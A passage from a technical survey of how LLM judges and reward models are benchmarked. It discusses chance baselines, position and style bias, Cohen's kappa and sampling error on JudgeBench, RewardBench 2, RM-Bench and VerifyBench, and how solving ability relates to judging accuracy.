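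A guesser that chose, tied and failed to answer as often as PandaLM did, with half of its choices correct, would have a *c* of 0.114 and a *t* of 0.684, so the formula gives it about 17%. PandaLM's 13.14% is a little lower, but the gap of under four points is just within sampling error. So PandaLM performed roughly like a guesser that usually doesn't choose. One likely reason is that it could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, so Tan and colleagues had to cut off the beginnings of many responses.

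Mistral-7B shows the effect of extreme position bias. With the basic prompt, it chose the response listed first in 624 of 700 trials and scored 7.43%. A guesser that chose the first response at the same rate, with no other information, would score just under 10%.

Tan and colleagues say that all their fine-tuned judges except Skywork's performed significantly below the random baseline of 50%. Seven of these eight judges scored at least 25%, the baseline for independent coin flips. The low scores are good evidence that the judges are sensitive to order or fail to choose, but weak evidence that they are worse than chance at recognizing correct answers.

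### Why reward models and judges aren't on equal terms

A reward model scores each response separately, so its two trials, one for each order, would be identical. If it could not tell correct answers from incorrect ones, it would still score 50%. An AI judge that could not tell them apart could score anything from 0% to 50%. In Nandakishore's tests, changing the order altered 0.19% of the decisions of Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, a reward model, and 21.88% of those of Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model used as a judge.

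This affects one of the JudgeBench paper's conclusions, that fine-tuned reward models generally do better than AI judges. Skywork made both kinds of evaluator from Llama 3.1 8B. The reward model scored 62.29% and the AI judge, called a critic, scored 53.43%. But on 18.86% of pairs, the critic picked a different response when the order was swapped. It never called a tie, so it was right in one of the two orders on each of these pairs. Counting half of them as correct gives an accuracy in a single order of 62.9%, about the same as the reward model's. By the same calculation, Skywork's 70B critic rises from 57.43% to 66.6%, above the 64.29% of the best reward model in the paper.

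There is still a case for the stricter rule, because a judge whose answer depends on the order is a nuisance in practice. Reward models have the advantage of avoiding this problem. Running the 8B critic in both orders and discarding the contradictions would keep 81% of the pairs, and the critic would be right on 66% of those. Order-consistent accuracy is a reasonable measure of how dependable a judge is, but single-order accuracy is better for comparing how well a judge and a reward model can identify the correct answer.

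### Choosing one response from four

RewardBench 2 scores most items by best-of-four accuracy, the share of prompts on which the correct response ranks above all three incorrect ones. Malik and colleagues chose this format partly because random guessing yields 25%, which leaves more room between a guesser's score and a perfect one.

The format is also harder for a good reward model, because the correct response has to win three comparisons. If a model gets each comparison right with probability *p* and the comparisons are independent, it gets all three right with probability *p*³. A model with 90% pairwise accuracy would then score about 73%.

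The three comparisons aren't quite independent, because they share the correct response's score. A correct response that beats one rival probably has a high score, so it is more likely to beat the others too. For a random scorer, independence would predict an accuracy of 0.5³, or 12.5%, but the true figure is 25%. Without assuming independence, a pairwise accuracy of 90% allows a best-of-four accuracy anywhere from 70%, if the scorer never fails more than one comparison at a time, to 90%, if it always fails all three together.

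Nandakishore's study scored the same RewardBench 2 items in both formats, leaving out the Ties domain, so its results show how far off the approximation is.

| Evaluator | Pairwise accuracy (%) | Its cube (%) | Best-of-four accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | 95.0 | 85.7 | 87.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.7 | 56.6 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8 | 43.6 | 67.5 |
| CLM-v0.1-8B | 59.3 | 20.9 | 35.1 |
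| Random choice | 50.0 | 12.5 | 25.0 |

The cube of pairwise accuracy predicts best-of-four accuracy well for the strong reward model but poorly for the weaker models. The two Qwen judges saw all four responses together in the best-of-four test, so their task also differed from the pairwise test. CLM-v0.1-8B, which picks among candidates by comparing numerical representations of the texts, scores barely above chance in both formats.

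### Rating each response or ranking all four

Malik and colleagues tried two ways of having an AI judge choose among four responses. In the ranking version, the judge sees all four and picks the best. In the rating version, it scores each response from 1 to 10 without seeing the others, and the response with the highest score counts as its choice.

Ratings remove position bias, but they are coarse. Malik and colleagues found that judges often gave several responses the same rating. If the correct response ties for the top rating with one other response, the judge gets half a point; with two others, a third; and with all three others, a quarter. This equals the expected score from breaking the tie at random, so a judge that rates every response 7 still scores 25%, whereas a judge that always calls a tie scores zero under the JudgeBench rule.

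Rankings allow finer distinctions, because the judge can compare the responses directly. But a judge that always picks the first response gets about 25% if the correct response's position is random, so the format doesn't penalise position bias as JudgeBench does. For each AI judge, Malik and colleagues report the better of the two results. This keeps an unsuitable prompt from lowering the judge's score, but also slightly favours AI judges over reward models, which have only one result.

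### The Ties score

In the Ties domain of RewardBench 2, where each question has several correct answers, the score is a weighted combination of two tests. One is whether every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one. The other uses the size of the scores, which ordinary accuracy ignores, and asks whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. If *C* is the set of correct answers and *W* the set of wrong ones, a natural way to write the second test is

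$$\min_{y \in C} r(x,y) - \max_{y \in W} r(x,y) \;>\; \max_{y \in C} r(x,y) - \min_{y \in C} r(x,y)$$

Suppose a question asks for a colour of the rainbow, and a reward model gives "red" 5.0, "green" 4.6 and the wrong answer "brown" 3.0. The gap between the lowest correct score and the wrong one is 1.6, and the spread among the correct answers is 0.4, so the model passes both tests. If it gives "red" 9.0, "green" 5.0 and "brown" 4.5, it still ranks both correct answers above the wrong one, but the spread is 4.0 and the gap is only 0.5, so it fails the second test. A policy trained on those scores would gain more reward by always saying "red" than by avoiding "brown". Malik and colleagues included the second test to discourage such arbitrary preferences among correct answers.

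A guesser does very badly here. With *m* correct and *n* wrong answers, random scores put every correct answer on top with probability

$$\frac{m!\,n!}{(m+n)!}$$

On a Ties question with seven correct colours and three wrong ones, random scores would rank every correct answer above every wrong one 1 time in 120. The overall RewardBench 2 score is the plain average of six domains, so if chance is near zero on Ties and 25% on each of the other five, it is about 21% for the whole benchmark.

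### Yes-or-no questions with unequal classes

In some benchmarks, the judge sees one response and decides whether it is correct. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests verifiers this way. Its standard set has 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect responses, so a verifier that always gives the same verdict scores 50%.

The harder version, VerifyBench-Hard, has 291 correct responses and 709 incorrect ones. Yan and colleagues selected items on which five strong models had split three to two, and they didn't balance the classes afterwards. A coin flipper still gets 50% on this set. A guesser that says "incorrect" at random 70.9% of the time, to match the true proportion, gets 58.7%, and one that always says "incorrect" gets 70.9%. GPT-4o gets 72.6%, which is only 17 more responses in 1,000 than always saying "incorrect".

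This kind of baseline can reveal a judge that gives the same answer to every question. In Nandakishore's tests, CLM-v0.1-8B scored 58.1% on HaluEval, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about hallucinations. That is significantly above 50%, but the model had given the same answer every time, and that answer was correct for 58.1% of the questions.

A simple remedy is to calculate accuracy separately on the correct and the incorrect responses and average the two. Any constant answer then scores 50%, whatever the share of correct responses. A developer would still want to see both accuracies, because accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one have different effects in training.

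### Sampling error

Even with the right baseline, a small benchmark gives noisy scores. If a judge's true accuracy is *p*, its score on *n* independent items will usually fall within

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

of *p*, where "usually" means 95% of the time. At 50% accuracy this is about 5 points either way for all 350 JudgeBench pairs. For the 42 coding pairs it is 15 points, so a coding score anywhere between 35% and 65% is compatible with a true accuracy of 50%. Four of the five reward models that Tan and colleagues tested scored exactly 50% on coding, which says very little about how good they are at it.

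When two judges see the same pairs, the margin of error on the difference between their scores depends on how often they disagree. If exactly one of them is right on 20% of the 350 pairs, a difference of less than about 5 points could easily be luck. Many neighbouring judges on the JudgeBench leaderboard are closer than that.

### Cohen's kappa

One way to put scores with different baselines on a common scale is to subtract the agreement expected by chance. Cohen's kappa does this with

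$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where *p<sub>o</sub>* is the share of items on which the judge agrees with the official label, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share on which they would agree if the judge kept its overall mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. For pairs in one order, with the correct response in first place half the time, *p<sub>e</sub>* is 0.5, so an accuracy of 75% gives a kappa of 0.5.

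On VerifyBench-Hard, a verifier that labels every response "incorrect" has *p<sub>o</sub>* = *p<sub>e</sub>* = 0.709 and a kappa of 0. If GPT-4o rejected 709 responses in total, its 72.6% accuracy would correspond to a kappa of about 0.34. A judge can therefore have skill and still be barely more accurate than a constant answer, because the constant answer benefits from the class proportions and the judge may not.

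Norman and colleagues used kappa in what they describe as the largest systematic evaluation of AI judges to date. In March and April 2026, they ran 21 models from nine providers on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, collecting about 541,000 judgments in 118 runs. One set of runs compared a single judgment per item with the official label. Another repeated the judgments three to five times in both orders to measure stability, and a third measured position and length bias. All runs used temperature 0. The researchers switched off or limited built-in reasoning in models that have it, so the results probably understate what some of these models can do.

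Kappa on JudgeBench ranged from 0.271 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6. On MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, it ranged from 0.376 to 0.511. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. The table shows JudgeBench results for six of the judges. The last column is an estimate that ignores ties. It equals the single-order accuracy minus half the flip rate, which is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes with the order of the answers.

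| Judge | Single-order accuracy (%) | Kappa | Flip rate (%) | Estimated order-consistent accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4 | 0.841 | 2.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6 | 0.875 | 2.2 | 94.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | 0.606 | 10.5 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.6 | 0.325 | 38.0 | 48.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 0.283 | 25.3 | 53.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 64.5 | 0.289 | 36.7 | 46.2 |

Using two orders instead of one changes GPT-4o-mini's score by 19 points and the scores of the two best judges by about one point. The choice matters much more for the 2024 results than for the strongest models of 2026.

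The study's headline claim about kappa needs more caution. Norman and colleagues report that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeds kappa by 34 to 41 points for every judge, and they attribute this gap to chance agreement of about one third among three balanced labels. But at that level of chance agreement, Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement of 0.849 would give a kappa of 0.77, not the reported 0.511. A more likely cause is that raw agreement excludes items that humans labelled as ties, while kappa includes them. The researchers also say that balanced labels raise chance agreement, when balanced labels actually lower it. Chance agreement is 50% if the judge and the labels both split evenly between two classes, and 82% if both split 90 to 10.

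The JudgeBench figures may have a similar problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy of 96.4% should give a kappa of 0.93 on balanced pairs, but its kappa is 0.841. The accuracy figure may leave out ties and unreadable verdicts. Gemini ranks first on accuracy and Claude Opus 4.6 second, but their order reverses on kappa.

Kappa is also uninformative when every item has the same official label. The usual way of loading RewardBench for AI judges always puts the better response first, so the official label is always "A". The judge's agreement with that label then equals the agreement expected by chance, and kappa is 0 even for a judge that is right on 95% of items. Norman and colleagues avoided this by randomising the positions.

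A judge can be consistent and still be wrong, so its verdicts need to be compared with known answers. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability in the study on MT-Bench, 0.992 out of 1, but it also had the worst position bias and consistently made the same biased choices. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, gives a similar warning about KR-20, a reliability statistic from educational testing that needs no answer key. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 180 short science answers against checklists, and 4.7% of its verdicts were wrong. KR-20 was 0.522 for its verdicts and 0.523 for the error-free ones, so the judge's errors had almost no effect on the statistic.

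### One benchmark, several protocols

Later papers don't all score JudgeBench as Tan and colleagues did. Norman and colleagues report one judgment per pair. Nandakishore ran both orders but reports 50% for a guesser that always picks the first response. The original rule would give that guesser 0%, so the reported accuracy can't be order-consistent. In *AdaJudge*, Miao, Liang and Du (2026) report scores of up to 66.0% for reward models, which aren't affected by the order of the responses. Comparing that 66.0% with an AI judge's order-consistent score would be unequal in the way described above.

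The effect can be larger than the differences being studied. Qwen 3 8B gets 61.1% in Nandakishore's results and 64.5% in Norman and colleagues' results, but its flip rate suggests that it would get only about 46% under the original rule. A reader unaware that the protocols differ might mistake this gap for the difference between a useful judge and a useless one.

Judges' rankings change less than their scores when the protocol stays the same. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li and colleagues ranked seven judges on each of six benchmarks by position robustness, meaning how well their verdicts hold up when the order of the responses changes. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.87, where 1 means an identical order. The judges ranked in the same order on JudgeBench and JudgeBench-Pro, a harder variant with added distractions, even though their scores were lower on the variant.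 But there were only seven judges, and some were far apart in ability, which makes a high correlation easier to get than it would be among judges of similar ability.

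## Separating correctness from length and formatting

RM-Bench tests whether style influences a judge, much as swapping the order of two responses tests whether position does. Liu and colleagues prepared each response in three styles and compared every version of the correct response with every version of the wrong one. If a judge prefers long or well-formatted text, its accuracy changes with the styles being compared.

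### Three versions of each response

By default, GPT-4o writes long answers with Markdown formatting such as headings, bold text and bullet points. Liu and colleagues kept these original responses as the most elaborate version. They then had GPT-4o remove the Markdown to make a detailed plain-text version, and summarise that version to make a concise one. Each prompt therefore has three correct and three wrong responses, which form nine possible pairs of a correct and a wrong response.

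| | Wrong: concise | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct: detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In easy comparisons the correct response is more elaborate than the wrong one, in normal comparisons their styles match, and in hard comparisons the wrong response is more elaborate. Each difficulty score is the average of three cells, which *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists individually. The overall scores weight chat, mathematics, code and safety equally.

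A scorer that ignores correctness and always prefers the more elaborate response would get every easy comparison right and every hard one wrong. In normal comparisons, both responses have the same style, so it should be right about half the time.

| Scorer | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always recognises the correct response | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Guesses at random | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
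| Always prefers the more elaborate response | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Always prefers the plainer response | 0 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

The average can't distinguish the last three scorers. *RightDiff* (2026) reports RM-Bench accuracy only as an average over the difficulty levels, which hides how much an evaluator relies on style.

A guesser scores about 50% on hard comparisons too. A score well below that means the evaluator systematically prefers the wrong response, and the obvious explanation is that response's style. A high score on hard comparisons is more ambiguous, because an evaluator can get one by preferring short answers. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses the three hard cells as a separate test of conflict between style and quality. An evaluator that always chose the plainer response would get a perfect score on that test, so the easy score is needed as a check.

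### The reward models of 2024

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. These four show the range of patterns.

| Reward model | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| Tulu 2.5 13B, trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 87.0 | 54.2 | 15.5 | 52.2 |

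Skywork's model had the highest average. Its hard accuracy of 46.6% is close to chance because it averages three low scores with a high one. The model scored 33.9% on hard comparisons in chat, 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. Since the four domains count equally, its hard accuracy on safety must have been about 93%. In the safety pairs, one response refuses and the other complies, which is easy to see at any length. In the other three domains, the model chose the more elaborate wrong answer about 70% of the time.

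A rough calculation compares the influence of style with that of correctness. Suppose that correctness adds *c* to the log-odds of choosing a response, and a more elaborate style adds *s*. If *L*(*a*) = ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)) is the log-odds for an accuracy of *a*, then

$$L(a_{\text{easy}}) = c + s, \qquad L(a_{\text{normal}}) = c, \qquad L(a_{\text{hard}}) = c - s$$

Hard accuracy falls below 50% whenever the effect of style, *s*, is larger than the effect of correctness, *c*. In mathematics, Skywork's model scored 87.6% on easy, 65.9% on normal and 28.4% on hard, which correspond to log-odds of 1.95, 0.66 and −0.93. Half the difference between the easy and hard log-odds gives an *s* of 1.44, and the normal log-odds give a *c* of 0.66, so style counted for about twice as much as correctness.

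Hard accuracy was below 50% for 13 of the 20 reward models with the highest averages. The Tulu model in the table came closest to following style alone. It was trained on Chatbot Arena votes, which length strongly influences, so its scores are what one would expect if training reproduced the voters' preferences for style but little of their knowledge. SOLAR's model had the opposite tendency and did worst when the correct answer was elaborate.

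Giving a reward model a separate output for correctness doesn't ensure that the output measures correctness. Nemotron-340B-Reward rates correctness and verbosity separately, and Liu and colleagues checked whether correct responses got higher correctness ratings, whatever their length. They did in the safety domain, but in mathematics and code the ratings of correct and wrong responses largely overlapped.

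### DPO models and classifiers

Liu and colleagues also compared DPO models with ordinary reward models, which they call classifiers. They used one 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2.5 model of each kind for each of four preference datasets.

| Training data | Average: classifier / DPO (%) | Normal: classifier / DPO (%) | Hard: classifier / DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 60.1 / 62.1 | 61.4 / 63.0 | 49.7 / 69.6 |
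| StackExchange | 56.9 / 59.9 | 60.3 / 63.0 | 23.7 / 37.2 |
| Nectar | 54.1 / 58.8 | 55.5 / 64.3 | 45.4 / 25.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 52.2 / 57.5 | 54.2 / 60.2 | 15.5 / 29.5 |

The DPO models had higher averages on all four datasets, and Liu and colleagues conclude that they have more potential as reward models. The normal scores also rose on all four, which supports this conclusion. But the Nectar model's hard score fell by 20 points, so the hard scores don't show a consistent reduction in style bias.

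DPO scores compare the trained model's probabilities with the starting model's, and this comparison seems to matter. When Liu and colleagues scored responses by the trained model's probabilities alone, the averages dropped to between 44.6% and 54.4%. One likely reason is that every extra token lowers a response's probability, so the raw probability favours short text. Dividing by the starting model's probability removes much of that effect. All of these models share one base model, so the advantage of DPO may not hold for others.

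### Where scores stand in 2026

The best evaluators of 2026 do much better, and some have almost no style gap. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter judge that can either name the better response immediately (fast mode) or reason in writing first (slow mode). The table compares both modes with earlier evaluators from the same paper.

| Evaluator | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) | Average (%) |
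|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 91.8 | 76.1 | 44.8 | 70.9 |
| GPT-4o | 83.4 | 75.6 | 58.7 | 72.5 |
| BR-RM-Qwen-14B | 92.0 | 88.1 | 77.6 | 86.1 |
| Fast-Slow 8B, fast mode | 79.4 | 80.1 | 81.5 | 80.3 |
| Fast-Slow 8B, slow mode | 89.5 | 87.8 | 87.4 | 88.2 |

Written reasoning doesn't explain all of the improvement. The fast mode has no style gap either, although it is less accurate overall. BR-RM-Qwen-14B also reasons before judging and matches the slow mode on normal comparisons, but it loses ten points on hard ones. Resisting style and finding errors seem to be partly separate abilities.

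Many general-purpose models still have a strong style preference. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu et al., 2026) tested 21 of them as judges on what should be the hardest of the nine cells, where a concise correct response competes with a detailed wrong one in Markdown. Kimi-K3 and Muse-Glimmer-30B scored highest, both at 83.6%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 62.6%, Gemma-3-27B 46.9% and Mistral-Small-24B 29.7%.

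*SteerRM* (2026) suppresses internal features linked to formatting to remove style bias from existing reward models. This raised the hard accuracy of one Gemma-based reward model from 39.1% to 44.8% and left its normal accuracy essentially unchanged. The model still preferred the wrong answer more often than the right one on the hard comparisons.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found that earlier corrections raised hard accuracy but consistently lowered easy accuracy, and it presents this as a trade-off to overcome. But a successful correction should lower easy accuracy somewhat, because the model no longer gets help from style. If Skywork's 2024 model had lost only its style preference, it would have scored about 74.7% at every difficulty level. Its easy accuracy would have fallen by 14 points, its hard accuracy would have risen by 28,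 and its average would have gone up. To reach the high eighties, the model would also have had to get better at recognising errors.

### What changes along with the style

The main weakness of RM-Bench's design is that summarizing a response removes content as well as length. When summarized, correct chat responses shrink from 423 tokens to 40 on average, while correct code responses shrink only from 664 to 503. A hard chat comparison can therefore set one accurate sentence against several paragraphs with a single mistake.

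Preferring the paragraphs is hard to defend when they get the main point wrong, as in the Schrödinger's cat example, but it is more reasonable when the error is minor. One of the examples used to show GPT-4o how to insert errors is a list of alternatives to the Chrome browser that wrongly includes two operating systems. A user might well get more from that list than from a sentence naming two real browsers. The official label may also be wrong if a summary drops the step or fact that made a response correct.

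This objection is weaker for mathematics and code. The concise responses in these domains are still long enough to contain most of a solution, and a program that fails its tests is of little use however well the response explains it. Yet Skywork's 2024 model had its lowest hard scores in these two domains. Missing content may explain part of the style gap in chat but is unlikely to explain the gap in mathematics and code.

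The step that removes Markdown also removes content. Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to leave the content alone, but correct safety responses fell from 385 tokens to 172, far more than removing asterisks and headings would explain. In their cat example, the Markdown version of the correct answer includes a Geiger counter, poison and a hammer, all of which are missing from the plain version. Comparisons between the two styles therefore don't isolate a preference for formatting.

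Longer versions can also make an error easier to find. One code prompt asks for a function that rounds numbers ending in .5 away from zero. The wrong program uses Python's built-in `round`, which doesn't do this. Both detailed versions falsely state that it does, but the concise version omits the claim. So a careful judge has more evidence against the wrong answer in a hard comparison than in an easy one. This could be one reason the fast mode of Wu and colleagues' judge did slightly better on hard comparisons.

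RM-Bench's design has some independent support. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether simple predictors could pick the official winner of a pair from surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. Chance is 50%, and their best predictor was right on 67.4% of pairs in MT-Bench, 62.4% in both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 54.7% in RM-Bench. In the original RewardBench, always choosing the shorter response is right on 59.7% of pairs.

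The RM-Bench test covered 3,981 pairs, three for each of its 1,327 prompts, so Chen and colleagues probably compared only responses in matching styles. If so, the result shows that correct and wrong responses look much alike within a style, but it doesn't apply to the hard cells, where picking the plainer response would be right nearly every time.

RM-Bench covers only length and Markdown. Liu and colleagues noticed that one Tulu reward model strongly preferred bare code to code with an explanation, a bias that the nine cells don't measure. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) estimated the abilities of 114 models from their answers on seven benchmarks and found that reward models specialise in stylistic preference over factual knowledge, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to RM-Bench.

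### How JudgeProfile reached 99%

Cao and colleagues also report a result that seems to show that judges can nearly solve RM-Bench without learning anything new about correctness. They asked their 21 judges to compare the responses in each pair on 87 attributes, such as correctness, conciseness and level of detail, with a separate query for each attribute and presentation order. They then combined each judge's answers with a logistic regression,

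$$P(\text{A is better}) = \sigma\left(b + \sum_{k=1}^{87} w_k d_k\right)$$

where *d<sub>k</sub>* records which response the judge thinks has more of attribute *k*, *w<sub>k</sub>* is the weight of that attribute, *b* is a constant, and *σ* turns the total into a probability. The judges themselves didn't change. Only the weights were new, and for RM-Bench Cao and colleagues fitted them to the labels of 860 pairs.

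On 286 other pairs, average agreement with the official labels rose from 65.1% to 94.4%. Eight judges reached 99% or more, and Mistral-Small-24B rose from 29.7% to 94.1%. The judges may have recognised the correct answers all along but given correctness too little weight.

Details in an appendix suggest that reweighting may have helped simply by favoring shorter responses. Every pair came from the single cell described above, which pairs a concise correct response with a detailed wrong one in Markdown. The longer response was correct in only 3.8% of the pairs, so always choosing the shorter one would score about 96%, higher than the average judge after reweighting. Cao and colleagues say that the clear style differences plausibly explain the large gain and that the other style pairings need separate tests. Weights that reward brevity would probably fail badly on easy comparisons.

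The same method lowered accuracy on JudgeBench, where correct and incorrect responses have nearly equal average lengths. Average accuracy fell from 73.2% to 70.9%, and Kimi-K3's fell from 93.5% to 80.5%. Better weights can't correct a judge's mistakes about which answer is right, and judges disagree more about correctness than about most other attributes. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on which response had more of a given attribute 83.6% of the time, but only 66.0% of the time for final-answer correctness.

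### Whether judges notice a change in meaning

A scorer that gave every response the same score would be unaffected by style, but useless. Chen and colleagues therefore measured both invariance (the share of verdicts that stay the same after an edit that preserves the meaning) and sensitivity (the share that change after an edit that should alter the verdict). In RM-Bench, a small gap between easy and hard accuracy is a sign of invariance, while normal accuracy depends on sensitivity.

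The researchers edited scientific claims to go further than the evidence allowed. Some edits widened the scope, for example from "this basin" to "all basins". Others stated the claim more strongly, for example by deleting "may" or adding "substantially". Control edits changed only the format, register or word order. Three annotators judged the direction of each edit. Of the 288 overreaching edits, 246 had the intended effect and met the required level of agreement, as did 96 of the 190 control edits.

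Seven judges graded the claims, each with a cut-off chosen to keep at least 90% of its verdicts unchanged after the control edits. On average, 94.5% of verdicts stayed the same after a control edit, but only 31.9% changed after an overreaching one. Verdicts changed after 38.3% of the edits to scope and 26.2% of the edits to strength. Sensitivity to overreaching edits ranged from 9.3% for Llama 4 Scout to 56.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

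These figures probably understate judges' ability in ordinary use, because a cut-off that protects invariance also blocks some justified changes of verdict. The judges were mostly small or inexpensive models, and an overstated claim is harder to spot than a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. The abstract describes how the two kinds of overreach respond to prompts that demand accuracy, but the paper later says this effect was "not measured here". The main finding still supports testing sensitivity directly instead of inferring it from a lack of bias.

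The study doesn't establish how length affects these judges. Chen and colleagues planned two control edits that would lengthen sentences without changing the claim, but dropped both because the annotators couldn't agree on whether the claim had stayed the same. Changing only the length was difficult even for a single sentence.

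## Why strong judges scored so low in 2024

Strong models scored poorly on JudgeBench, but style bias explains little of this, because one model wrote both responses in each pair and the correct and incorrect ones were almost equally long on average. The table gives some of the original results for evaluators without extended reasoning. Tan and colleagues prompted the general-purpose models to write their own answer before comparing the two responses. All the scores are order-consistent, so a judge that guesses could score anywhere from 0% to 50%.

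| Evaluator | Kind | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General-purpose model | 64.29 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Reward model | 64.29 |
| Skywork critic, 70B | Fine-tuned judge | 57.43 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | General-purpose model | 56.86 |
| GPT-4o | General-purpose model | 56.57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | General-purpose model | 47.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General-purpose model | 40.86 |
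| Prometheus 2 8x7B | Fine-tuned judge | 40.29 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | General-purpose model | 33.14 |

All five reward models scored between 59% and 64%, partly because the order of the responses can't affect them. Eight of the ten fine-tuned judges scored below 41%. Tan and colleagues also ran five general-purpose models on four older benchmarks for judges, and the best model did better on all four than on JudgeBench.

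### Judging and solving

Perhaps a judge can't recognise the correct answer to a question it can't answer itself. To test this, Tan and colleagues had four models solve the JudgeBench questions. Each cell below gives a model's accuracy as a solver, then its score as a judge.

| Model | Knowledge (%) | Reasoning (%) | Math (%) | Coding (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.7 / 50.7 | 53.1 / 54.1 | 58.9 / 75.0 | 73.8 / 59.5 | 54.57 / 56.57 |
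| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.0 / 62.3 | 62.2 / 66.3 | 60.7 / 66.1 | 88.1 / 64.3 | 64.57 / 64.29 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48.1 / 55.8 | 63.3 / 54.1 | 67.9 / 69.6 | 66.7 / 50.0 | 57.71 / 56.86 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 / 49.4 | 42.9 / 42.9 | 37.5 / 64.3 | 64.3 / 26.2 | 40.29 / 47.14 |

(The paper has Llama's solver scores for reasoning and math the other way round, but only this arrangement fits the number of questions in each category and the overall score.)

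For three of the four models, the overall judging and solving scores are within about two points of each other, and all four models rank in the same order on both tasks. Tan and colleagues conclude that judging and solving are highly correlated. The similar scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the two tasks have different baselines. Guessing can score up to 50% on judging, but only about 10% on solving ten-option questions and close to 0% on solving programming problems. GPT-4o's solving score was also bound to be middling, since the benchmark kept only questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. The shared ranking of four models may just mean that better models are better at both tasks.

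All four models scored higher at judging than at solving in math, by 2 to 27 points, and lower in coding, by 14 to 38 points. The size of each coding gap is uncertain because there are only 42 coding pairs, but the direction is the same for every model. Gemini's 26.2% in coding is about what independent coin flips would score, which suggests that its judgments often contradicted each other. Tan and colleagues suggest that errors in math are easier to spot and that code is harder to evaluate.

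Strong judges may have scored low partly because some problems have many correct answers. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that more correct answers make a problem easier to solve, because a solver needs only one of them, while a checker has to tell any correct answer from any wrong one. A programming problem has many correct solutions, so a judge that has written a good program of its own still has to trace two unfamiliar ones without running them. In math, it can often just compare final answers.

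Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, turn this kind of comparison into a formula. They assume that a judge without a reference answer works out its own answer and approves a response only if the two agree. Let *c* be the probability that the judge's own answer is correct, and *ρ* the probability that it has reached the same wrong answer as the incorrect response. If the judge flips a coin when neither response matches its own answer, it prefers the correct response with probability

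$$c + \frac{1 - c - \rho}{2} = \frac{1 + c - \rho}{2}$$

GPT-4o solved 54.57% of the questions. If its wrong answers never matched the incorrect response, the formula would give it an accuracy of 77% in a single presentation order. Norman and colleagues measured 66.7%, which implies that slightly under half of its wrong answers matched. This estimate is rough because it combines two experiments and the formula doesn't suit the coding pairs. Still, that much overlap is plausible when a model judges its own mistakes.

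Chen, Wei and colleagues checked the formula on tasks with known answers. Claude Sonnet solved 26.7% of five-option research mathematics questions, where guessing would solve 20%. As a judge, it ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one to the same question 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. It solved 56.7% of factual questions and ranked the correct answer higher 73.5% of the time, a little below the formula's limit of 78.3% if no errors match. One result exceeded the limit, with Claude Haiku reaching 79.4% on graduate-level science questions, where the limit was 69.4%. That figure comes from comparing answers to different questions, so a judge can raise it by giving higher scores to easy questions.

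A much larger experiment shows that the link between solving and judging ability depends on how hard the problems are. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, then judge one another's responses one at a time. Overall, better solvers were better judges. On problems of medium difficulty, the relationship was nearly linear, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard problems, better solvers had little or no advantage, and in mathematics judging accuracy levelled off at around 65%, when chance would give 50%.

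Zhou and colleagues also found that the judges tended to write their own solution and compare the response with it, much as the formula assumes. In 39.1% of the verdicts that rejected a correct response to a hard problem, the judge's own solution contained a mistake. Failing to solve the problem is therefore a major cause of bad verdicts, but most of the false rejections must have had another cause or involved a mistake that the analysis missed.

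### When checking is easier than solving

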